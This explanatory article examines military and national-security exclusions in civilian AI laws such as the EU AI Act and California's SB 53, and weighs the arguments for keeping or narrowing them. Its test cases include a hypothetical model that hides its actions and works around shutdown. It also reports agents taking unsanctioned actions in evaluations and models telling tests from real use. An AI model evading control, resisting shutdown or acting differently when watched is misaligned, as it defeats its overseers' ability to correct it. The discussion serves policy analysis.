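# Military, defense and national-security exclusions from civilian AI laws

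## What the exclusions are and which dangers they concern

Military, defense and national-security exclusions are clauses that exempt armed forces, intelligence agencies or their suppliers' work from an artificial intelligence law that would otherwise apply. The European Union's AI Act, the frontier AI statutes of California and New York, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI all contain such clauses. They are short, often a single line, and lawmakers have drafted them in quite different ways. Some exempt a whole system from the law, while others only let a company redact a paragraph.

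How much an exclusion matters depends on what other rules apply. An army outside the AI Act is still bound by the laws of war, its own country's statutes and its own orders. People disagree about whether those are enough to deal with the worst accidents that military AI could cause.

### What a civilian AI law does

A civilian AI law is a statute or treaty that sets general duties for those who make, sell or use AI. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the fullest example. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and fall on providers and deployers. In an example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the provider is the company that develops a CV-screening tool and the deployer is the bank that uses it. Before selling the tool, the provider must assess and reduce its risks and document how it works. Afterwards, the provider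 must report serious incidents. The bank must name a person to oversee the tool and must act on problems it notices. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €35 million or 7 percent for practices that the Act bans.

The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, even to civilians, because an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for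 stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is much narrower. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the companies that train them. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk that a single incident, of a few listed kinds, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation,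 and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, borrows much of California's wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Most of these duties require a company to find out what could go wrong and to tell someone outside the company, and an exclusion can remove either requirement.

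### Four ways to draft an exclusion

The exclusion in the EU AI Act depends on a system's purpose. The Act does not apply to AI systems insofar as anyone, whether a ministry or a private contractor, sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision). This exclusive-purpose test is hard to apply to dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military or security uses.

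Nearly every duty in California's SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which the law defines to exclude risks from "Lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion does not exempt any company or model. A developer that sells to the Pentagon must still publish its framework and report incidents, but it need not count the dangers of what the Pentagon lawfully does with the product. Whether federal activity is lawful has to be decided under other law, because SB 53 has no test of its own.

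SB 53 also exempts a frontier developer from any duty that "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between the developer and a federal body. The idea came from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) contains nearly the same phrase. The people who negotiate the contract therefore decide where the law stops applying. If the contract is classified, outsiders cannot check whether a conflict exists.

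The mildest technique is to let developers withhold information from the public. SB 53 requires developers to publish certain documents, but lets them redact these where necessary to protect, among other things, "the national security of the United States". The developer must still do the work the law requires and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Most people would call each of four kinds of provision "the military exemption", but they leave very different amounts of the law in force. Suppose a company sells a frontier model to the public and uses a copy of it to build a targeting tool solely for an air force. An exclusion by purpose removes the air force's tool from the law but not the public product. Under an exclusion by harm, the model remains regulated, and the company leaves only the risks of the air force's lawful operations out of its assessments. An exclusion for conflicting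 contracts has no effect unless a contract term, perhaps one on secrecy, makes it impossible to obey both the statute and the contract. Where the law only permits withholding information, the company still does everything the statute requires but can black out the sensitive pages.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI rules in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and finds that exclusions for defense recur across them. The survey does not count defense rules themselves, because governments often leave them unpublished and a researcher cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a long study of the risks from the most capable models, also leaves military uses out of scope, though it acknowledges that they matter.

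### The rules that may apply instead

Five kinds of rule can fill the space that an exclusion leaves.

International humanitarian law is the treaty and customary law that governs the conduct of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take feasible precautions beforehand. None of these rules mentions AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes this law, argues that they apply anyway because they do not depend on the technology used. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) goes further, arguing that a weapon its user cannot reliably direct at a military target is already illegal, and that a system whose behavior keeps changing after activation may well be such a weapon. Article 36 of Additional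 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a weapons review, in which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether its use would be lawful. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) points out that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

Human rights law covers much military and security activity in peacetime. It protects rights such as life and privacy against the state, so it is relevant to armed police, surveillance and intelligence work. States disagree about how far it protects people outside their territory.

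A legislature governs its own military and intelligence agencies through domestic statutes on the armed forces, such as the defense authorization act that the US Congress passes each year. These statutes can forbid a practice, withhold money for it or require a report on it.

Defense policy consists of the directives, memoranda and strategies that a government issues to its own forces and agencies and can change or waive without the legislature's approval. The best-known example in this field is the US policy on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses this phrase alongside the duties of humanitarian law.

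Contracts are the last kind of limit. A company that supplies a model to a ministry may write limits on the model's use into the agreement. Those limits bind the two parties, and usually nobody else can enforce or even read them.

These rules differ most in who can undo them. A state cannot rewrite a treaty alone, and other states can complain if it breaches one. A defense minister has to obey a statute, but the country's own legislature can repeal it. A directive is an instruction that a government gives itself, so it lasts only as long as the government wants it to. Because soldiers follow orders, a directive may ordinarily constrain an army more than a treaty that no court enforces. It is weakest when the office that issued it no longer wants the constraint.

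Weapons reviews are partly an external duty and partly self-regulation. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to review new weapons, and according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, the vast majority of states have joined. But each state reviews its own weapons, and a post on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2019) quotes the drafting history of Article 36 for the view that a state's finding of lawfulness is not binding internationally. The United States has never ratified the Protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy, so even its duty to conduct reviews is self-imposed.

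### Four test cases

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) counts the military exclusion among the AI Act's gaps. It also summarizes a list of military AI risks from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, in which the main dangers to global security are miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Such lists tend to be abstract, and concrete accidents make it easier to see which rule, if any, applies.

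In Case A, an army launches several hundred armed drones that find and attack vehicles on their own inside a marked zone. Some leave the zone, and others misidentify what they find there. They strike large numbers of civilians before anyone can recall them.

In Case B, an AI tool that helps a nuclear power's officers interpret radar and satellite data falsely shows them an incoming attack. The commanders have minutes to decide whether to launch. The tool shapes what everyone in the chain of command believes, though it does not fire any weapons itself.

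In Case C, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent, a model that carries out long computer tasks on its own, to break into a foreign network. The attack spreads beyond its target, and hospitals and power companies lose their systems, including some in countries not involved in the dispute.

In Case D, a company adapts a frontier model for a government's classified network. The model begins to evade its operators' control by hiding what it does and working around attempts to shut it off. Hardly anyone outside the building knows the model is there.

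The technology for the drones in case A already exists. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) surveys AI-enabled autonomous weapons deployed around the world, some of which have been used in combat. An autonomous weapon system is usually defined as a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition includes some very old devices, such as land mines. According to the ICRC, armies mostly use the newer kinds against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under the supervision of a human who can intervene. The ICRC worries that armies are loosening those limits just as swarms arrive.

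A warning tool like the one in case B is not an autonomous weapon, because a human makes the decision. The ICRC's paper excludes such decision aids from its scope, so the long debate about "killer robots" does not cover case B. Nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack and decide on and order a response) had false alarms long before AI.

For cases C and D, the public evidence comes almost entirely from civilian models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each described agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten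 evaluation runs. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluations can miss dangerous capabilities. Nothing suggests that running a model on a classified network solves this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) assumes that military systems will likely have the same weaknesses as any others, which seems right for a model that a ministry buys from the same company as everyone else.

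Lawmakers already considered some of these dangers when writing civilian AI laws. SB 53's list of catastrophic incidents includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The European Commission names escape from human control as a systemic risk. Cases C and D involve these kinds of harm, with a government operating the model.

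### Three views

One view is that military AI belongs under defense and humanitarian law, because each state is responsible for its own security and public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" (EU AI Act, *Recital 24*). A second view is that civilian AI law should cover at least some military and security uses. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) argued for this while the Act was still a draft, and critics such as a contributor to Verfassungsblog support it by pointing out that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. A third view is that military AI needs binding rules of its own, which is why the ICRC (2026) urged states to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons at a review conference in November 2026.

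## The view that military AI belongs under defense and humanitarian law

People who defend the exclusions generally think that other law already governs military AI, or should, and that a civilian AI law is the wrong place to regulate it. They give five main reasons, often several in one paragraph. Some would justify a total exclusion, which leaves armed forces out of a civilian law altogether. Others would justify only a modified regime, in which the law still applies but with duties adapted to military work and inspectors who hold security clearances.

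### Who has power over national security

The European Union can legislate only where its treaties allow, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state alone. On this view, the EU has no power to tell an army or an intelligence agency how to use AI, and the exclusion merely reflects that limit. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act cites this as a reason for excluding both defense and national security. Finabel (2026), which writes for Europe's land forces, calls the exception "duly justified" on the same ground. American states face a comparable limit, because the Constitution bars them from regulating the federal government's operations. A legislature with full power over its own forces, such as the US Congress or the UK Parliament, cannot use this argument.

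The EU's highest court has limited this argument more than governments would like, holding that a national measure to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". Even the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* includes this line. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, infer that the treaty did not require the AI Act to exempt security or defense. They suspect that the Commission wanted to avoid a legal dispute with member states.

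Governments can answer that those rulings concerned telecoms companies that had kept customers' data for the state. The EU ordinarily regulates companies that sell services in the single market, but not how an air force picks its targets. This is a good argument for excluding a state's own military operations from EU law entirely. It is much weaker for the private contractors who build the systems, whom the Act also exempts. The EU's lack of power is also no reason for national parliaments to do nothing, and the argument leaves open what each country's own law should require.

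### Whether humanitarian law is the better fit

Even if the EU had the power to regulate military AI, many officials would still object that a civilian AI law is the wrong instrument. A product-safety law relies on checks before sale, but whether a strike is acceptable depends on the target, the people nearby and what the commander knows at that moment. Humanitarian law already deals with those questions, and armies employ lawyers to apply it. On this view, the use of force should stay under humanitarian law.

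Defense ministries have stated this view publicly many times. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) calls humanitarian law "an effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework" for new military systems. In *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the US delegation called it "robust and coherent" and warned that new rules could soon be obsolete. Reuters (2026) reported that the United States and Russia still opposed new binding rules in March 2026, arguing that existing law suffices. The European External Action Service's *Military Advice on the Artificial Intelligence Practical Implementation Roadmap* (2025), which EU member states agreed in May 2025, states that military AI must follow the same principles of armed conflict that govern other weapons.

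The best evidence for this view is the variety of military situations. The UK ministry points out that a battle at sea, or a fast air-defense system, may justify more autonomy than a crowded city. Mako and Al-Thani describe the same reasoning in American policy (*Human Responsibility Retained*, Lieber Institute, 2026). A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input in real time than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) over a town. A general duty of human oversight, drafted with hiring software in mind, would not settle how much human input each system needs.

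But humanitarian law applies mainly in armed conflict, and within armed conflict mainly to attacks. It plainly applies if the drones in case A strike a town during a war, but mostly does not if they do so during a peacetime exercise. In case B, there is no attack until somebody launches in response to the false warning, and in case D, the model hides its actions from its operators but there is no attack. Neither system is obviously a weapon, so a weapons review may never cover them. In 2022, ECNL raised the more everyday example of a force on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission that scans faces and emotions in a crowd, and asked whether that counted as a "military purpose" at all.

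Humanitarian law also has weaknesses in the situations states wrote it for. Constantino and van der Linden observe that enforcement comes years late, if at all, and does nothing for the victims. Mako and Al-Thani cite accounts from Gaza in which Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each target an AI system proposed. They concede that American doctrine differs markedly from Israeli practice. Still, a flexible standard of human judgment can become a formality when the list of targets is long enough.

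Defenders reply that other rules and procedures supplement humanitarian law. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify says in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that defense procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory". The UK ministry lists testing, operator training and risk management before use, and investigations afterwards. It also expects to review a weapon again if an update materially changes it. Defenders can argue that the state should fix any gaps in these procedures rather than apply a law written for civilian uses, such as hiring software, to weapons.

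Lucilla Sioli, who heads the Commission's AI Office, accepted before a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that the Act leaves out military uses, but added that from 2 August the Commission could request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them directly, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. That could help in case D if the commercial model already had the fault, but not if the changes made for the classified network caused it.

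Both replies concede that humanitarian law is not enough by itself. The remaining argument supports separate rules on the use of force. It gives little reason to reject all duties to test or report, because testing a model for attempts to evade control is much the same job in a ministry as in a company. Someone can also object to using civilian law without wanting looser rules. In a statement included in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), Austria questioned the choice to regulate police work through "a market regulation tool", but also complained that the Act's exceptions for live face recognition went too far.

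### Secrecy and who may inspect

Civilian AI laws depend heavily on disclosure through registers, technical files and incident reports. For a weapon, these would reveal, respectively, that it exists, how it works and how it fails, the last of which an enemy would most want to know. If the harm from disclosure outweighs the gain in safety, the state has a reason to keep military systems out of the law. Recital 24 contains only a hint of this argument, in its reference to the "operational needs" of national security. The UK ministry says more directly that security work limits how far it can involve outsiders.

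But somebody must still write a report, even if secrecy restricts who may read it. The need for secrecy is as much a reason to use inspectors with security clearance as to have no inspectors. The House of Lords committee that examined AI in weapons told the UK government that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability," and noted that Parliament has established ways of handling sensitive material. The ministry did not disagree. It had given the committee closed briefings, and it promised to share suitable information on classified programs. On transparency more generally, the committee said it had not yet found that the government's practice matched its assurances, and the ministry accepted that it had more to do.

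Some agencies that work in secret already have legal duties and outside supervision. Constantino and van der Linden use Dutch intelligence as their example. The Netherlands' Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 requires the services to attend to data accuracy and completeness and to use trustworthy algorithmic models. The two lawyers think these duties may be close to the AI Act's requirements on human oversight and accuracy. The CTIVD, an independent committee with access to classified files, supervises the services and has published a report on the automated tools they use to search open sources. The lawyers count this in favor of the exclusion, at least for the Netherlands, since the country already has suitable rules. They worry about member states whose intelligence services have worse records.

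Police work offers a second comparison, and here the evidence comes from the governments themselves. Henning, in *The Member States' Wish List*, published a text that the Council put forward in the final AI Act negotiations in December 2023. The text excludes systems used exclusively for military or defense purposes. It also lets police use live face recognition, including against terrorism, on conditions:

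- A judge must authorize each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first but must request authorization within 48 hours, and if the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the results.
- Police must notify a regulator of each use, and the regulator must report to the Commission every year. Neither the notices nor the reports contain "sensitive operational data".

The governments behind this text evidently thought that outside approval and partial reporting were compatible with counterterrorism. Neither is a perfect comparison for military AI. The number of authorizations is easier to publish than the conditions in which a missile's guidance fails, and a judge who approves a search does not check whether the software works. The Dutch law is a closer comparison because it covers the quality of the algorithms. But it is still a law about intelligence gathering, and an inspector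 who can judge whether an agency handled data properly may not be able to tell whether a model is concealing what it does.

A ministry could also reply that every extra inspector is a possible leak, and that no state will show its weapons to an office in Brussels staffed by other countries' nationals. This is a fair objection to EU inspectors, but a national inspectorate outside the chain of command would largely meet it. The need for secrecy therefore justifies a modified regime, with classified reports and no public register, but falls well short of justifying a total exclusion.

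### Rivals who do not bind themselves

The next argument is that no state should accept limits on its own, because it will field weaker forces than a rival that ignores them, nobody can compel the rival to accept the same limits, and losing a war is worse than most accidents. In *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Clapp (2025) describes a growing arms race in which China and the United States compete for the lead and Russia invests heavily.

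The EU's military advice of 2025 warns that premature bans "could leave the EU vulnerable", because its forces might fail to develop defenses against Russian or Chinese systems. The UK ministry expects adversaries to use legal instruments in bad faith, holding back others' research while pursuing unsafe uses themselves. It therefore refused the Lords committee's request to define autonomous weapons, since campaigners tend to treat any official definition as the first step towards a ban. A speaker in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) objected that the lack of a definition allows the government to say it has no fully autonomous weapons.

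American officials make the argument most bluntly. In a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the US defense department is now called, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research means getting a model to pursue what its makers intend but can also mean agreement between departments. He tells officials to arrange for the armed forces to receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

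Most of these statements are about bans or delay. A duty to test a targeting system, or to tell a cleared inspector when it fails, does not ban any capability. Such a duty also protects the state that adopts it, since the country with the faulty warning tool in case B may well be the first to suffer. The EU's military advice itself accepts restrictions that follow a thorough legal, strategic and operational assessment. Critics also doubt that adopting AI quickly makes a military stronger. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the American plan rewards adoption rather than reliability. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, participants questioned whether a lead in technology automatically becomes a military advantage.

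A defender of this view can reply that even modest duties take time. Hegseth wants feedback from the field within days and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. An outside assessment before every update would make that impossible. This objection is serious during a war and supports quick procedures and emergency waivers, but it is much weaker for a system that a ministry develops over several years of peace.

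The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about fit, which relies on armies having strong procedures of their own. Hegseth's memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Officials cannot easily cite their internal testing rules as the reason they need no statute and then treat the same rules as obstacles. If competition pushes a ministry to drop its own safeguards, that is a reason to put minimum safeguards into law, where such a board cannot waive them.

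### What governments would accept

The last argument is that the AI Act's supporters were right to accept the exclusion, because governments would have rejected an act that covered their security forces, and a law that protects people from civilian AI is better than no law.

There is good evidence that governments cared a great deal about the exemption for security and defense. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, obtained minutes of meetings between the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 the French representative told the others that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". The ambassadors approved the Council's negotiating position that day with the exemption in it, and ministers formally adopted it on 6 December. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its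 position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, the exemption reflected "the will of a number of Member States". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting. A source in the European Parliament said their side had lost the fight.

France and its eight supporters could have blocked the law in the Council. Blocking takes at least four governments that represent over 35 percent of the EU's population, and these nine represent more than 40 percent. But the minutes that Maggiore and colleagues quote don't show that they would have used that power. The dispute was also mainly about national security, since the original draft already excluded systems made exclusively for military purposes. France wanted a broader exemption that any authority could use where national security required it. It is therefore hard to tell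 from this evidence whether governments would have accepted, for example, confidential incident reports from their armed forces. They did accept a compromise with conditions on live face recognition.

The argument that the law could not pass without the exclusion is somewhat circular when governments make it, because their own votes are the obstacle. It is more persuasive from a member of parliament who had to choose between a law with the exclusion and no law. Even then, it justifies only as much exclusion as was needed to win the votes, and only for as long as that is needed. The EU reopened the AI Act in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, so the text agreed in 2023 can be changed.

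## The view that civilian AI law should cover military and security uses

Most of the pressure to remove or narrow the exclusions comes from European civil liberties groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the European Digital Rights network (EDRi), and Statewatch, which monitors policing and border control. These groups and some academic lawyers object that the EU AI Act regulates a bank's hiring software but not a surveillance system that a government uses solely for national security.

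### What the critics ask for

Some want the whole exclusion deleted, and others only part of it. In March 2022 ECNL proposed striking "national security" from the draft and clarifying what "military purposes" meant, which would still have exempted military AI. EDRi and six other groups endorsed the proposal, according to EDRi's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022). Korff (2022), in *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments*, a paper for ECNL, went further and found no justification for exempting military or dual-use AI. Korff would ban any such system whose results nobody can explain or challenge, and put the rest under the Act's high-risk duties. Read strictly, that ban would outlaw much modern military software, because engineers often cannot explain why a neural network classified an image as it did.

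Others accept that national security can justify an exception but want somebody to check each one. Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024), in *Packed with Loopholes*, call for a case-by-case assessment under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. An open letter published by Amnesty International (2023) also opposed a "blanket" exemption. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, propose a test based on EU court rulings on telecoms data. A government would need a judge's prior approval and a time limit, and would have to show that the threat was genuine and either present or foreseeable. They leave open whether those rulings extend to AI. Such a test suits a surveillance operation, which has a target and an end date, better than a weapon that an army keeps for twenty years.

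A more modest demand is that a few duties always apply. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) reports that ECNL and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, asked for risk and impact assessments of military and security systems before deployment and throughout their use.

Two other critics expect the courts to settle much of this. Statewatch, in *Automating Authority*, predicts years of litigation over the Act's security exemptions. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), argues that the exclusion conflicts with EU case law because it covers private companies as well as governments.

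### Banned practices under a security label

The AI Act bans practices that lawmakers considered unacceptable. Police may not use live facial recognition in public, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Companies may not build face databases by scraping images from the internet, and employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions. But these bans do not apply to systems that fall outside the Act. ECNL warned in 2022 that governments could reintroduce a banned system by using it exclusively for national security. Day and colleagues give mass biometric surveillance as an example, and point out that the Act's technical safeguards would not apply either.

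A government doing this would be hard to catch, because security programs are often classified. The best-documented cases are refusals to disclose information about ordinary welfare software. Since 2017 Spain has used a program called BOSCO to decide who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish civil society group, asked for the source code in 2018, and the government refused on national security grounds. In 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to provide access. Prabu and Wisniak also report that Serbia, which is outside the EU, gave the same reason for denying its equality commissioner access to an algorithm used in social services.

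Neither program was a banned practice, and both predate the AI Act, but the two cases are good evidence that governments will claim a security purpose for things that have little to do with security. Defeating that claim in Spain took seven years, much longer than a government would need to use live facial recognition for one election campaign.

### Defense systems in police and border work

Police can later acquire a system built for an army. The Act applies from that point, even if the civilian use is brief, Emanuele Gambula of Lexify told Besliu. The Act requires the developer of a civilian high-risk product to document its data and tests while building it, but does not require this of a military developer. The military system's training data may be classified, or may be about people who never consented. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi argues that regulators who first see the system when it is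 transferred cannot fully examine how its makers collected the data or what they assumed.

ECNL cites Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. According to ECNL, NSO originally developed it only for national security, but government agencies used it in criminal investigations and to spy on ministers, journalists and dissidents. Pegasus is a hacking tool, so the example is evidence about how security technology spreads, not about AI in particular.

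The European AI projects that Besliu describes could follow the same route, though she does not report that any has. Indra, a Spanish company, leads a €13.5 million European Defence Fund project on automated cyber defense for military networks. It also sells IndraMind, a product for both defense and civil infrastructure. Hensoldt, which takes part in an €18 million project on military AI, makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft. Hensoldt says that nobody has used these computers or sensors for civilian purposes. Neither company has explained what stops data and tools from passing between its military and civilian work, and no EU institution has the authority to track a system after its Fund project ends.

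Some companies already supply both civilian agencies and the military. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) notes that Europol, the EU border agency Frontex, French intelligence and several German police forces use Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir. NATO acquired a version of Maven, Palantir's military system, in 2025.

The critics' own account of the Act suggests that a product built for police from the start might not be checked very thoroughly either. According to Statewatch, security agencies often need no external assessment and can skip some procedures in urgent cases. They register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. The Act also gives the EU's large border and migration databases until the end of 2030 to comply.

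Even a self-assessment leaves a technical file that an inspector can read later. Gambula points out that defense procurement also produces records, but these may not cover how often the system misidentifies people at a demonstration. One answer to Ajanovic is to let a regulator refuse any transferred system whose maker cannot document its history. The maker would then have to keep proper records or rebuild the system for civilian use. This would address the transfer problem without bringing the original military use under the Act.

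### Ordinary policing and the Hungarian case

The line between national security and ordinary public security is unclear enough for governments to exploit. ECNL observed in its 2022 proposal that a developer cannot know whether investigators will use a tool on a drug gang or a bomb threat. Vogiatzoglou adds that EU law defines the two kinds of security in very similar terms, and that the difference depends partly on how serious and immediate a threat is, which nobody can determine when a product goes on sale.

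Campaigners use Hungary as their example. On 18 March 2025, within 24 hours and without public debate, its parliament passed amendments that effectively banned LGBTQ demonstrations such as Budapest Pride. Attending a banned march became a petty offense, punishable by a fine of up to €500 according to eucrim's *Hungary*. The amendments also let the authorities use facial recognition to identify suspects in every petty offense, including jaywalking. Previously they could do so only for petty offenses that carried a custodial sentence.

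EDRi's *Legal analysis*, by ECNL, EDRi and two other groups, describes how the facial recognition system works. Police send a still image to the system, which Hungary's forensic institute runs. The software compares the face with records made from identity cards, passports and driver's licenses. It returns the five closest matches, and an officer chooses from them.

The groups argue that this amounts to the "real-time" identification that the AI Act bans, because police could identify marchers while they were still in the street. They inferred this from the text of the Hungarian law and asked the police to confirm it. A European Commission spokesperson said legality would depend on whether police identified people live or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*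 reports that observers saw facial recognition vans at the Budapest and Pécs marches that year.

Hungary had not invoked the national security exclusion for any of this when Prabu and Wisniak wrote in February 2026, although they thought it easily could. The stated purpose of the law was to protect children, and the campaigners' legal argument is that the police were doing ordinary law enforcement, which the Act covers. Hungary is therefore an example of policing that a government might relabel as national security, but not of a government doing so.

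The Hungarian case also shows that deleting the exclusion would not ensure that the law is enforced. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) records that the groups believed the ban already applied and urged the Commission in September 2025 to act against Hungary. ECNL reports that the use of facial recognition was still unchallenged a year after the amendments.

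Hungary then got a new government in 2026. In June, prosecutors dropped charges against two Pride organizers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026). In October, parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ "propaganda" from the child protection law, according to Meduza's *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions* (2026). The amendment that extended facial recognition to all petty offenses was to a different law.

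### Threats to rights and threats of catastrophe

Nearly all of these objections concern rights. The groups worry that people will stay away from protests, or will be harmed by decisions they cannot understand or contest. A separate objection is that the exclusions remove scrutiny from the uses of AI that could kill the most people.

Fewer organizations make the catastrophe-based case, and those that do are not necessarily asking to extend civilian law. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, comes close when it describes the AI Act's exclusion as a "double blind spot" covering both domestic surveillance and targeting and lethal force. Its main example is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls. Investigations point to human failure rather than AI, but the Pentagon confirmed that it was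 using AI tools in the war, and more than 120 members of Congress demanded to know what part AI had played in choosing targets. The think tank does not regard the current AI Act as a model for military rules, and thinks an extension unlikely while the EU is trying to reduce regulation.

The rights-based case supports the catastrophe-based one up to a point. ECNL argues that legislators were excluding the contexts in which AI "arguably" poses the greatest threats to fundamental rights. Those rights include the right to life, so the drone attack on civilians in case A is a rights violation as well as a disaster. Korff also wants independent experts to test systems continuously for errors, including false positives. The false warning of a nuclear attack in case B is one, and such testing might find the fault in time.

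However, many of the remedies that rights groups want work only if an affected person knows about the system and can complain. In case B nobody could complain before the missiles were launched, and in case D the model hides what it is doing even from its operators. Statewatch also points out that the Act does not protect affected people outside the EU, so people in a bombed town or a hacked hospital elsewhere would gain no rights under it even if the exclusion were removed. Stricter duties on the developer might still make them safer.

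The rights-based case is therefore a good argument for independent checks on security agencies, but only a partial one for checks on armies. It does not establish what a military inspector should test for, such as how a drone swarm behaves when an enemy jams its signals.

### Whether other laws already fill the gap

A system excluded from the AI Act can still fall under other European law. Vogiatzoglou argues that data protection law still covers much security work, because EU courts exempt only what governments do entirely by themselves. If an intelligence agency's software uses personal data that an internet provider or the police first collected, those rules apply. The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU member state and has no general exclusion for national security. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), written by the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, accepts that states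 must still act proportionately when they use AI for national security.

Vogiatzoglou also doubts that many companies will use the exclusion. A company that sells to both police and intelligence agencies would have to maintain one version that complies with the Act and another that does not, which may not be worth the money. This argument is plausible for surveillance software, but it does not apply to a missile-warning system, because only armed forces buy one.

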